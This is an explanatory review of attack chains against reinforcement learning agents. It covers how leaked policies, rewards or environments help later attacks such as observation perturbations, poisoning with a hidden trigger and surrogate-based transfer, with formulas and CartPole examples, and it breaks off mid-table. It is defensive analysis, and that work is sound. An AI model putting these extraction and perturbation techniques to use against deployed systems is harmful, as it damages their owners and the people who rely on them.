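# Attack chains in reinforcement learning: how leaked information enables later attacks

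## What an attack chain against a reinforcement learning system is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its feedback. Researchers and companies have applied it to games, robots, self-driving cars, power grids and medical dosing. Such a system can leak information its owner meant to keep private, and it can misbehave when somebody tampers with what it sees or learns from. Researchers mostly study these two failures separately, but an attack chain links them. In the leak step, an attacker obtains something private about the system, such as a working copy of it. In the attack step, the attacker uses that information to change what the system does or learns. The system under attack is the victim, and researchers often call the leak a "stepping stone" to the attack.

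### The parts of a reinforcement learning system

CartPole is a simple simulated control task used in many of the studies. A cart slides along a short track with a pole hinged on top, and a program has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The program is the agent, and everything else (the cart, pole, track and physics) is the environment. At each time step, the state of the environment is described by four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole. The information the agent receives is called the observation. In the simulator this is the same as the state, but on a real cart the agent would rely on a sensor to measure the state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes state from observation because agents in practical tasks often cannot see the complete state. The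 distinction also matters for security, because an attacker who corrupts the sensor changes the observation without changing the state.

The agent responds to each observation with an action, pushing the cart left or right, and receives a reward of one point for every step the pole stays up. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the pole tips too far, the cart leaves the track or the attempt reaches its step limit (500 in the common version). A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards, and trajectories of a competent agent are called demonstrations.

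The rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes is its policy, written $\pi$ and nowadays usually a neural network. Training searches for a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows policy $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a CartPole state from which the pole will stay up for 500 more steps has a value of about 99, and one from which it will fall in ten steps has a value of about 9.6. Values like these could help an attacker work out when a wrong push would do the most damage. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama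 and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack by Kos and Song that uses the value function in roughly this way, to do the same damage while interfering less often.

During training the policy keeps changing. In deployment the owner typically freezes it, though some systems go on learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places the poisoning of a model in the training stage, and attacks that fool a finished model or draw information out of it in deployment. So a chain that begins with a deployed policy can end in poisoning only if the victim trains again. The poisoning incidents it lists, such as the attempts on Gmail's spam filter, all relied on models that kept updating after release.

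### What can leak, and through what access

| What leaks | What that means for CartPole | How an attacker can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Which way the agent pushes for each observation | Model extraction: training a copy on the victim's inputs and outputs |
| The training algorithm and its settings | Which learning method the owner ran, with what discount factor | Telling algorithms apart by the action sequences they produce |
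| The reward or a safety constraint | A hidden penalty for nearing the end of the track | Inverse reinforcement learning: working back from behaviour to the goal behind it |
| The environment | The length of the track, the weight of the pole | Working back from the policy to the world it learned in |
| The training trajectories | Whether the owner trained on one particular recorded episode | Membership inference: testing whether a given record was in the training data |

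Some of these leaks occur together. Ilahi and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the victim's learning algorithm from its actions, then used that algorithm to build the copy. In their survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) cite Pan and colleagues, who inferred facts about an agent's environment from the transition matrix, the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another.

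An attacker gets at this information by querying, by watching or by reading. Querying means choosing an observation, say a pole three degrees off vertical on a stationary cart, and noting the push that comes back. Someone who only watches has to take the episodes as they come, and a competent agent seldom lets the pole get near falling, so the watcher learns little about what it would do there. Reading needs no contact with the victim at all: MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* covers attackers who train a stand-in model from collected data, model architectures and pre-trained models. (MITRE is a US non-profit research organisation. The entry belongs to ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.)

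An attacker learns less from querying a policy than from querying an image classifier. According to *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2020), most black-box studies of classifiers assume that the model returns a score for every class. Wu and colleagues point out that a deployed policy typically exposes only the action it chose, which in CartPole is a single bit. The attacker also may not know which observations are realistic enough to be worth sending.

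The same property can make a model more vulnerable to one kind of leak and less vulnerable to another. In the supervised studies that Rigaki and Garcia review, a model that has overfitted (learned its training examples too closely) is easier to attack by membership inference but harder to copy. Training a classifier to withstand perturbed inputs also made membership inference easier. If that also holds for policies, which is not guaranteed, hardening a system against the second step of a chain could make the first step easier.

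### What can follow

In an observation perturbation, the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the observation $o$ so that the policy picks a different action:

$$\pi(o + \delta) \neq \pi(o), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough to escape notice. Suppose the pole leans half a degree to the right and the agent should push right. If the attacker shifts the reading to half a degree left, the agent pushes left and the pole falls faster. One such push rarely matters, and much of the research concerns when to attack. Ilahi and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues perturbed only a quarter of the inputs and did as much harm as earlier attacks. Sun and colleagues built a model that predicts both the environment's next states and the agent's actions, then used it to pick the most damaging moment to attack. They needed to perturb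 one or two steps in a driving simulator and two Atari games, which shows fairly directly how knowledge of the policy and the environment can help an attacker.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead alters rewards, training data or the environment's behaviour so that the agent learns the wrong policy, for instance by reversing the reward whenever the cart is left of centre. Ilahi and colleagues report that Kiourti and colleagues planted a hidden trigger by changing 0.025% of the training data, and the agent performed normally until the trigger appeared. For poisoning, knowing how the victim learns matters more to the attacker than knowing how it currently acts.

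A third route is to put another player into the environment, leaving observations and training data untouched. CartPole has only one player, so this attack needs a different environment, such as a wrestling or goalkeeping game between simulated bodies. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents whose movements made the victim play badly even though it perceived them correctly. Such an opponent has to practise against the victim many times, and a good copy of the victim would let the attacker do this in private.

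### Why a copy is useful

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients from them. A gradient shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each number in the observation would shift the policy's output. To find a good perturbation, the attacker then has to do little more than move every input slightly in the harmful direction. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's behaviour and has to guess or probe. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its parameters.

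The attacker can get around this problem with a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the victim while they design the attack. Because they own the surrogate, they can compute all its gradients. MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model* describes such models, which ATLAS calls proxies, as a way to simulate complete access to the target offline. The attacker then tries the finished perturbation on the real victim and hopes it transfers, meaning that it fools the victim too. Perturbations often transfer, but not always. In Behzadan and Munir's early experiments on the game Pong, 70% of the perturbations worked when carried from one network to another, according to the figure quoted by Ilahi and colleagues.

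How well a surrogate serves depends on what exactly it has copied. Rigaki and Garcia, following Jagielski and colleagues, separate two aims. A thief who wants a free product needs a model that does the task as well as the original. A thief who is preparing an attack wants fidelity, a model that decides as the original does, mistakes included. For a policy with a few discrete actions one can measure fidelity as the share of $N$ test observations on which surrogate $\hat{\pi}$ and victim $\pi$ agree:

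$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(o_i) = \pi(o_i)\right]$$

Even in CartPole, a policy can meet one of the two aims without the other. One policy may let the cart drift and correct late while another stays near the centre of the track. Both keep the pole up for 500 steps, so the score alone would not distinguish them, yet they push in opposite directions in many states. The measured agreement between two policies also depends on which observations are tested, because they may agree almost perfectly on calm states and differ on the ones an attacker wants to exploit.

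### Is a stolen policy a privacy matter?

The literature classes model extraction, or copying a model, as a privacy attack, even though some models, such as a CartPole policy, contain no personal details. Rigaki and Garcia acknowledge that extraction is strictly an attack on confidentiality. They include it because earlier work groups it with privacy attacks, and because they think stealing a model's function may also count as a privacy breach. They also cite Veale and colleagues, who argue that if membership inference can reveal that a particular person's record was in the training data, the model itself might count as personal data under the European Union's data protection law. A copied model could then carry the same obligations as a copied database.

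Vassilev and colleagues treat the difference between "confidentiality" and "privacy" as one of usage. They note that "confidentiality" is the traditional term in computer security, while the machine learning field has tended to use "privacy" for both a model's secrets and people's data. In a footnote to their taxonomy, they explain that a privacy violation in this context means the loss of confidential information about a model, and that harm to individuals, such as identity theft, would be a further event. In ATLAS, MITRE gives commercial motives for *Extract AI Model*, which are to avoid paying per query and to steal intellectual property.

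"Confidentiality" seems a better word than "privacy" for most of what follows, because what leaks is usually a policy and the leak harms its owner. A dosing policy trained on patients' records is a harder case, because the same leak could expose the patients. The choice of word also affects how readers interpret the evidence. "Privacy leaks enable attacks" sounds like a finding about personal data, but the studies that surveys cite for it are mainly about copied models.

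### Where the stepping-stone idea comes from

Rigaki and Garcia use the phrase twice. In their introduction, they mention it in passing and give no experiment to support it. In their account of extraction, they cite Papernot and colleagues (2017) and Juuti and colleagues (2019) for copies that lead to perturbation attacks, and Nasr and colleagues (2019) for copies that lead to membership inference. All three studies concern supervised learning. The study by Nasr and colleagues is also a loose fit, because elsewhere in the survey Rigaki and Garcia describe it as membership inference by an attacker who already has white-box access. It is evidence of how much such access helps an attacker, but it does not test whether a copy made from the outside would work as well.

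Rigaki and Garcia wrote that they knew of no privacy attacks on reinforcement learning. They had missed at least two from 2019: the environment inference attack by Pan and colleagues and a policy-copying attack by Behzadan and Hsu.

Ilahi and colleagues did make the point for reinforcement learning in the same year. They divide attackers into active ones, who want to change the agent's behaviour, and passive ones, who want to learn about the model or the reward and can use what they learn to copy the model or attack it. The division comes from a 2018 review by Behzadan and Munir. Ilahi and colleagues cite two studies of extraction. In the first, Behzadan and Hsu copied a policy by imitation, designed perturbations on the copy and used them against the original. The second is by Chen and colleagues, and here the survey's authors mention a later attack only as something that a copy makes possible.

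Five years later, Wu and colleagues cited the same two studies and added one by Zhuang and colleagues, whose method copies a policy with little prior knowledge of its inputs. They called extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning "limited". They also mentioned Chen and colleagues' argument that extraction and imitation learning are equivalent. Like Ilahi and colleagues, they classified extraction as an attack that perturbs the model, which is awkward because copying a policy doesn't change the original.

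In these two surveys, the claim that a copied policy leads to a stronger attack rests on one completed chain, which Behzadan and Hsu demonstrated in CartPole. Neither survey reports what the same attacker would have achieved without the copy. The surveys may omit relevant studies, and the original papers may contain more than the summaries convey. Still, three extraction studies, only one of which is described as leading to a later attack, are thin evidence for a claim that surveys routinely make.

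The standards documents contribute wording but no experiments. In the NIST taxonomy of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models by goal into three separate categories, availability, integrity and privacy. Extraction is a privacy attack and observation perturbation, which they call "evasion", is an integrity attack, so a chain from one to the other has to cross categories. They acknowledge this link, writing that even when an attacker cannot modify a system's data, code or parameters, access to them "may still be crucial for mounting stronger white-box attacks". They also call membership inference a building block for extracting training data, which is a chain from one leak to another.

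ATLAS is more explicit and lists the same act twice. Querying a model and training a copy on its answers appears as theft in the extraction entry and, in almost identical words, as preparation in MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication*, which describes the copy as a valuable resource for staging an attack. In the next step, MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, the attacker optimises an attack on proxies they have full access to, then uses it on the target, where it should work if the proxies are similar enough. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging*, the entry for this phase, warns that some of the preparation is hard to prevent because it happens offline. A defender therefore has to break the chain while the attacker is still collecting information or at the final attack.

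### The gain from the leak, and the baseline

The best reason for caution about how much a leak contributes is that ATLAS also lists ways to obtain a proxy without copying the victim. An attacker can train one on representative data or use an existing one, as in MITRE's *Use Pre-Trained Model*. If a proxy built without information from the victim works nearly as well as a copy, the leak has contributed little, however effective the final attack is. Some evidence suggests that this can happen. Wu and colleagues report that Fan and colleagues designed attacks on a policy trained with one algorithm and found that they remained effective against policies trained with others, although some had to interfere more often.

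The quantity of interest is therefore a difference. Let $D$ be the drop in the victim's average return under attack. Then

$$\text{gain from the leak} = D_{\text{with leak}} - D_{\text{without leak}}$$

where the two attackers have the same perturbation size, the same number of queries and the same access to the environment. Some invented numbers for CartPole show how much hangs on the second term. An undisturbed victim scores 500. Random noise of the permitted size brings it down to 480. An attacker who trains a CartPole policy at home, without ever touching the victim, and transfers perturbations from it gets the score down to 200. An attacker with a stolen copy gets it down to 150. The gain from the leak is 330 points against random noise and 50 against the home-trained surrogate. Both figures would be honest, and they suggest very different things about how much money to spend on keeping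 the policy secret.

In CartPole, a surrogate trained at home is a strong alternative to a copy of the target model because anyone can download the simulator. For a warehouse robot or a private trading system, the attacker may have no environment to train in, so a copy would presumably be more useful. An attacker with query access could also skip the copy and use the queries for the attack itself. Ilahi and colleagues describe attacks by Xiao and colleagues that estimate the useful directions by querying the model directly. Some attacks may require hardly any knowledge. Ilahi and colleagues also summarise work by Huang and Zhu in which attackers ranging from fully informed to "blind" could all mislead a learning agent by falsifying its cost signals.

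An experiment that measures only how far the victim's score fell therefore doesn't show what matters most, which is how much of that fall the leak caused and what the same attacker could have done without it.

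## Formal reasons why a leak should help a later attack

An attacker can ignore leaked information, so the best possible attack with a leak is at least as good as the best possible attack without one. This holds for any leak and any attack, but it doesn't show whether the leak helps a lot or not at all, and real attackers may not find the best attack. There are more informative arguments for particular leaks, mostly from research on imitation and image classifiers, but some are weaker when applied to a policy under attack.

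### Copying a policy as imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a program to do a task from demonstrations, usually without rewards. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) argue in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* that an attacker who copies a policy is solving the same problem. Their attacker has much the same information as a robot learning from a human teacher. The attacker runs the victim in its normal environment and records the states and the chosen actions, but doesn't know the network, the training algorithm or how confident the victim was in each action.

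Let $a_i$ be the action of the victim $\pi$ in state $s_i$, and $\hat{a}_i$ the action of the copy $\hat{\pi}$. Chen and colleagues call an attack a $(\delta, \xi)$-extraction if, for every sequence of states $s_1, \dots, s_T$,

$$\left| \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, \hat{a}_i) \right| \le \delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[ d(\{a_i\}, \{\hat{a}_i\}) \right] \le \xi$$

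Here $\delta$ bounds the difference in return (the perturbation, earlier written $\delta$, is written $\eta$ from now on). The second tolerance, $\xi$, bounds the distance $d$ between the two policies' action distributions, so $\xi$ is the measure of fidelity.

Their Theorem 3.1 starts from an attacker who already owns a good imitation algorithm, one that keeps the distance $d$ below some value $\kappa$ on every sequence of states. Let $t$ be the expected number of steps on which the copy and the victim act differently. The attacker can then carry out a $(\delta, \xi)$-extraction under three conditions:

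- the attacker searches the same hypothesis class, meaning the same set of candidate policies, as an imitation learner looking for the victim's policy would;
- the largest reward available on $t$ actions is smaller than $\delta$;
- $\kappa \le \xi$.

(The paper prints the last inequality the other way round, which looks like a mistake, because a distance below $\kappa$ is only sure to be below $\xi$ if $\kappa$ is no larger than $\xi$. The experiments set the two equal, so the direction doesn't affect their results.) In CartPole, which gives one point per step, if a copy disagrees with the victim on five steps out of 500, those steps are worth at most five points, so any $\delta$ above 5 would satisfy the condition on rewards.

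The proof is short because the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. The guarantee on the imitation algorithm is already the fidelity half of the definition. For the return half, the victim and the copy earn the same reward wherever they act alike, so only the steps where they act differently can make their returns differ. The printed proof counts only the copy's reward on those steps, which is wrong whenever the victim scores a point and the copy scores nothing. Using the largest reward over all states and actions fixes this, as long as no reward is negative. But in Pong, where a player loses a point for missing the ball, the victim might earn $+1$ on a step where the copy earns $-1$, and the difference of 2 exceeds the largest reward.

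It is less clear how an attacker would obtain such an algorithm. No finite set of recordings can guarantee good imitation on every sequence of states, and the theorem gives no number of queries that would come close to that guarantee. In the proof, the attacker also feeds randomly selected states to the victim, but in the paper's threat model the attacker runs the victim without manipulating the states.

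The theorem's condition on hypothesis classes also doesn't require the attacker to use the victim's training algorithm, because two algorithms can train networks with the same architecture and so search the same set of policies. Chen and colleagues read the condition as requiring the same algorithm, and this motivates their classifier for recognising it. Knowing the algorithm may well help, as their CartPole experiments suggest, but the theorem doesn't imply that it does.

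### What one wrong action does to the next state

The most serious weakness is that the definition compares both policies on the same fixed list of states, while a running policy partly determines which states it reaches. For example, the copy might push the cart left where the victim would have pushed right, leaving the pole leaning further than it did in the recorded episodes. The copy has few or no examples of such states, so it is more likely to err again.

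Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of this compounding the worst-case loss grows with the square of the length of the task. Let $p$ be the probability that the copy picks a different action from the victim, measured on states the victim visits, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps when each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

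$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi) + T^2 p$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $T = 500$, one would expect $0.01 \times 500 = 5$ errors if the states stayed fixed, and the copy would look excellent. The bound allows up to $500^2 \times 0.01 = 2{,}500$ points of additional loss. Since a CartPole episode has only 500 points to lose, the bound is correct but uninformative until the error rate falls below one in 500.

Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight in the sense that some problems do produce quadratic growth, so one can't dismiss it as careless algebra. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* explains the growth by imagining a learner that is completely lost after its first mistake. The expected loss is then

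$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(1-p)^{t-1}(T - t + 1)$$

which comes to about 402 of the 500 points for the same 1% error rate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) accordingly caps the bound at the length of the task. Ross and colleagues cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, in sequence prediction, whose formula matches a learner that each slip switches from right to wrong or back again. With these numbers it gives about 225 mistakes. So an error rate of 1% can mean 5, 225 or 402 lost steps, depending entirely on what a mistake leads to.

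CartPole is probably closer to the mild end, because a good controller can usually correct one wrong push. For this case, Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most points a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The copy then scores at most $uTp$ below the expert, or 15 points if $u = 3$, but $p$ must now be the error rate on the states the copy itself reaches. To keep that rate low, their DAgger algorithm runs the copy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the copy visited, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. An attacker could do the same only if it can query the victim rather than just watch it, which is a formal reason to expect better copies from querying.

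*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakened that reason considerably. It showed that the quadratic growth is specific to training that counts mismatched actions. If the learner instead minimises the logarithmic loss (a penalty that rises steeply as the learner gives the expert's action less probability), and both expert and learner use one deterministic policy for all time steps, the worst-case loss of reward grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The paper also proved that, under the same conditions, querying the expert has no general advantage over learning from recordings. In tests on a simulated walking robot, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps didn't increase the copy's shortfall as a share of the available reward. However, the main guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates the learner searches, which an attacker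 who doesn't know the victim's network can't be sure of.

For robots, the theory is less encouraging to an attacker. CartPole has two actions, but a robot arm's motors take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic copy learned from recordings alone can suffer an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system is stable, so that disturbances die out on their own. In a simulation built to be hard in this way, sending no control signal eventually did better than every learned copy. Policies that commit to several actions at once, or recordings that cover a wide enough spread of states, can avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies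 both remedies. Knowing how the system moves can also help, so an attacker who gets an accurate simulator from a leak of the environment is better placed to copy the policy than one with recordings alone.

How much this matters depends on how the attacker uses the copy. In an observation-perturbation attack, the victim chooses the actions and the attacker consults the copy only on states the victim has reached, so at first the relevant figure is the five errors in 500. But a successful attack pushes the pole into states the victim seldom visits, where there are the fewest recordings and the copy is least reliable. An attacker who runs the copy in a simulator to train an opponent against it faces compounding errors from the start.

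### Why a surrogate needs the right gradients

The standard formula for turning a gradient into a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_{o}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, o, y) \right)$$

In this formula $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $o$ for the observation, $y$ for the correct output and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, so every input moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, no other perturbation within that limit raises the loss more. The total effect is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so tiny changes add up when there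 are many inputs. CartPole has four inputs, while the Atari policies attacked in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) take four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.

A policy has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues treat its preferred action as the correct one and change the observation to make that action less likely. Deep Q-networks estimate a value for each action and always pick the highest. A very small change to the observation almost never changes the pick, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. For these networks, they therefore converted the values into probabilities first. An attacker whose only data are recorded actions has a similar problem. Each record shows which side of a decision boundary an observation lies on, but not how far away the boundary is or in which direction.

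For example, a victim with two inputs picks "right" when $w \cdot s > 0$, with $w = (2, -1)$. In the state $s = (0.10, 0.05)$, it picks "right" with a margin of $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$. Two attackers have each trained a surrogate that also picks "right" in this state. Each attacker may change every input by 0.06, and moves the inputs against the signs of its own surrogate's weights.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
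|---|---|---|
| Weights | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(1.5, 0.5)$ |
| Surrogate's score in this state | 0.125, "right" | 0.175, "right" |
| Perturbation | $(-0.06, +0.06)$ | $(-0.06, -0.06)$ |
| Change in the victim's score | $-0.12 - 0.06 = -0.18$ | $-0.12 + 0.06 = -0.06$ |
| Victim's new score | $-0.03$, picks "left" | $0.09$, still picks "right" |

The perturbation computed from surrogate A flips the victim's action, but the one from surrogate B doesn't, because B has the wrong sign on the second weight. A's weights are wrong too, but their signs are correct, so A produces the same perturbation as the victim's real weights would. In this state, stealing the exact weights would not help an attacker who already has A. With B, the attacker would need to move each input by more than 0.15 to succeed, compared with more than 0.05 with A.

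More data of the same kind might not have exposed the problem with B. All three policies pick the same action in every state where the magnitude of the second number is less than twice that of the first. An attacker who had recorded only such states would measure a fidelity of 100% for both surrogates. The difference would appear only in more unusual states, which a competent victim may rarely enter. Testing the perturbations on the surrogates wouldn't have helped either. Neither perturbation is large enough to change the action of the surrogate that produced it, so a cautious attacker would have discarded both, including the one that works.

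Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out the general relationship for classifiers. If the loss is roughly linear near the observation, and $\varepsilon$ now limits the overall length of the perturbation, then a perturbation designed on a surrogate with loss $\hat{\ell}$ raises the victim's loss $\ell$ by

$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert_2 \cos\varphi \;\le\; \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert_2$$

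where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker would achieve. In the example, the cosine is 0.99 for surrogate A and 0.71 for B, so under this kind of limit B would still deliver 71% of the white-box effect.

The formula also gives an expression for the gain from the leak at a single observation. If a stolen copy has cosine $c_1$ with the victim and a home-trained surrogate has cosine $c_0$, the copy adds

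$$\varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert_2 \,(c_1 - c_0)$$

to the victim's loss. With $c_0 = 0.7$, even a perfect copy could improve on the home-trained surrogate by at most about 43%. The size of the victim's gradient multiplies everything, with or without a leak, so a victim that overreacts to small changes is an easier target for both attackers.

A more faithful copy of the target does not always produce a better attack. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks typically transfer better from simpler surrogates. The loss of a complex model varies more with the particular data used to train it, so an attacker can exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share. An attacker who reproduces every irregularity of a complex policy might therefore do worse than one with a smoother approximation. They tested this on digits, faces and Android malware rather than policies, but it is reasonable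 to guess that the finding applies to policies too.

Later theorems give lower as well as upper bounds on the success of transfer. *TRS* (2021) proves a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers between two classifiers. The bound rises with the similarity of their gradients and falls when the models are less smooth. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also derives a lower bound from gradient similarity and smoothness. Both bounds concern single inputs, with no later states.

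These arguments all assume that networks are close to linear over small distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its fast-gradient perturbation usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the attack direction crosses more region boundaries than random directions do. The fast-gradient method often works anyway, but its formulas are approximations, so even a white-box attacker using it may miss the most damaging perturbation.

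### What behaviour reveals about goals

Recorded behaviour also carries information about what the agent learned to achieve. If a cart always turns back well before the end of the track, even when carrying on would steady the pole sooner, a natural guess is that its owner penalised the ends. Inverse reinforcement learning turns such guesses into a search. The attacker proposes a reward, computes the best behaviour under it, compares that with the recordings and adjusts the reward until they match. *An Invitation to Imitation* describes the closely related method of inverse optimal control in the same terms, as finding a cost function for which planned behaviour mimics an expert's. Formally, the attacker looks for a reward $r$ under which the victim's policy is at least as good as every alternative $\pi'$ in every state:

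$$V^{\pi}_{r}(s) \ge V^{\pi'}_{r}(s) \quad \text{for all } \pi' \text{ and } s$$

If the search recovers a reward, the attacker has more than a list of actions and can predict what a capable agent would do in situations nobody has recorded or after the environment changes. The reward also shows which outcomes the owner wants to avoid.

Many rewards satisfy these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every policy equally good. Doubling every reward in a solution gives another solution. In a less trivial example, one CartPole agent earns one point per step, while another earns nothing until the pole falls and then loses one point. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no step limit, an episode of $n$ steps returns $100(1 - 0.99^n)$ to the first agent and $-0.99^n$ to the second. The first return is always 100 plus 100 times the second, so the two agents rank all policies identically.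 An attacker could not tell their rewards apart with any amount of observation, even of perfect agents in every possible state.

The ambiguity matters little to an attacker who only wants to predict the victim in its usual environment, since any reward that fits the recordings will do. It matters more to an attacker who wants to recover hidden constraints. A cart may stay near the middle of the track because the ends carry a penalty or because the middle is the easiest place to balance, and the recordings could be identical in both cases. Any practical method for recovering constraints has to add assumptions, such as a preference for simple rewards, to pick one explanation.

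The inequalities also assume that the victim is optimal. A real policy makes mistakes, and the search may attribute a mistake to a strange preference. Imitation avoids this because copying an error doesn't require explaining it. An attacker who wants to exploit the victim's errors therefore has reason to copy the policy rather than infer its goal.

### Why timing an attack takes planning

Suppose the attacker wants to interfere as rarely as possible. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, treat the choice of moment as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. At each step their attacker either leaves the observation alone, at no cost, or pays a cost $c$ to make the victim take its worst action. When the episode ends, the attacker receives $R_{\max} - R$, the points the victim failed to score. Without discounting, and with the score so far included in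 the state, the attacker's own value function $W$ satisfies

$$W(s) = \max\left\{\, W(s_{\text{leave}}),\; -c + W(s_{\text{perturb}}) \,\right\}$$

where $s_{\text{leave}}$ and $s_{\text{perturb}}$ are the states that follow from each choice.

To find the worst action, the attacker needs an estimate of the value $Q(s, a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. When the pole is upright and still, the victim can easily recover from either push, so the two values are nearly equal and a perturbation is wasted. When the pole is already tipping, the values can be far apart. Striking only when this gap is large ignores the effect of repeated attacks, because $Q$ is the return when the victim acts undisturbed after the one bad action. Two wrong pushes in a row may topple a pole that would have survived either alone. An attacker has to plan ahead to find such sequences.

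Behzadan and Hsu use values learned by an imitation of the victim, rather than assuming that the attacker can read the victim's own. This makes their method a formal case for using a leak as a stepping stone to a later attack. However, the original method calls for the optimal values, which depend only on the environment and the reward. Anyone with a simulator and the reward could learn them without observing the victim, and the attacker in this study has a copy of the environment and sees every reward. The attacker needs to observe the victim only to learn how it behaves when left alone, including any states in which it is already close to a mistake. That information could help a lot if the victim is flawed, but hardly at all if it is near-perfect.

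The set-up also assumes that every perturbation succeeds. This separates deciding when to attack from working out how, but a real attacker has to do both with the same imperfect copy. If each perturbation independently succeeds one time in three, a plan that needs two successful perturbations in a row works one time in nine.

### Why the size of the gain remains open

We can't infer from these arguments how much a leak would help an attacker in a real system. One reason is that the gain depends on the victim's margins. In the two-input example, surrogate A can lower the victim's score by 0.18 and surrogate B by 0.06, so the better surrogate makes a difference only for margins between 0.06 and 0.18. Both attacks succeed when the margin is smaller, and both fail when it is larger. If most of a victim's margins were outside that range, a leak that greatly improved the attacker's gradients would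 make almost no difference to how often the attack succeeded.

An owner, who has the real weights, can at least estimate the most that a stolen policy could add to an attack. The owner measures how far the return falls under a white-box attack and under the same attack designed on an independently trained surrogate. The difference approximates this maximum if the white-box attack is close to the best available. Both measurements require running the victim, because a flipped action may not reduce the return if the victim recovers, but may lose the reward from the rest of the episode if it doesn't.

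## Simulator experiments that copy the policy and then attack it

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers ran at least five simulator experiments, mostly in simple games, in which they built a stand-in for a trained policy and used it to attack the original. These experiments were the original evidence for the claim that a stolen policy makes an attack easier. But the attackers started with very different amounts of information, and only some of the researchers checked what an attacker could do without the stand-in.

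The earliest of these attacks is the policy induction attack of Behzadan and Munir (2017), which aims to steer what a deep Q-network learns during training. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who trains a second network to minimise the expected return and computes perturbations with the fast gradient sign method. It is unclear how much this attacker knows about the victim, because *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) gives two incompatible accounts. In its review of earlier work, the attacker periodically samples the victim's parameters and architecture, but in its comparison table the attacker sees neither.

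If the first account is right, the attacker does not need to copy anything. If the second is right, the attacker trains a replica using the victim's algorithm and environment but not its behaviour. The 70% transfer rate in Pong that Ilahi and colleagues quote for Behzadan and Munir would then measure how well an attacker can do without a stolen policy.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) credit Behzadan and Munir with showing that perturbations work on deep Q-networks, and say that Huang and colleagues later supported the finding. The later work repeated only the attack step. In the other four studies, the attacker does learn from the victim's behaviour.

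| Study | What the attacker sees | How the attacker makes the copy | Where | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Hsu | States, actions and rewards, plus a replica of the environment | Deep Q-learning from demonstrations | CartPole | Copies made from fewer observations |
| Xiao and colleagues | The victim's value for every action | Policy distillation | A driving simulator, two Atari games, two simulated bodies | Surrogates trained independently |
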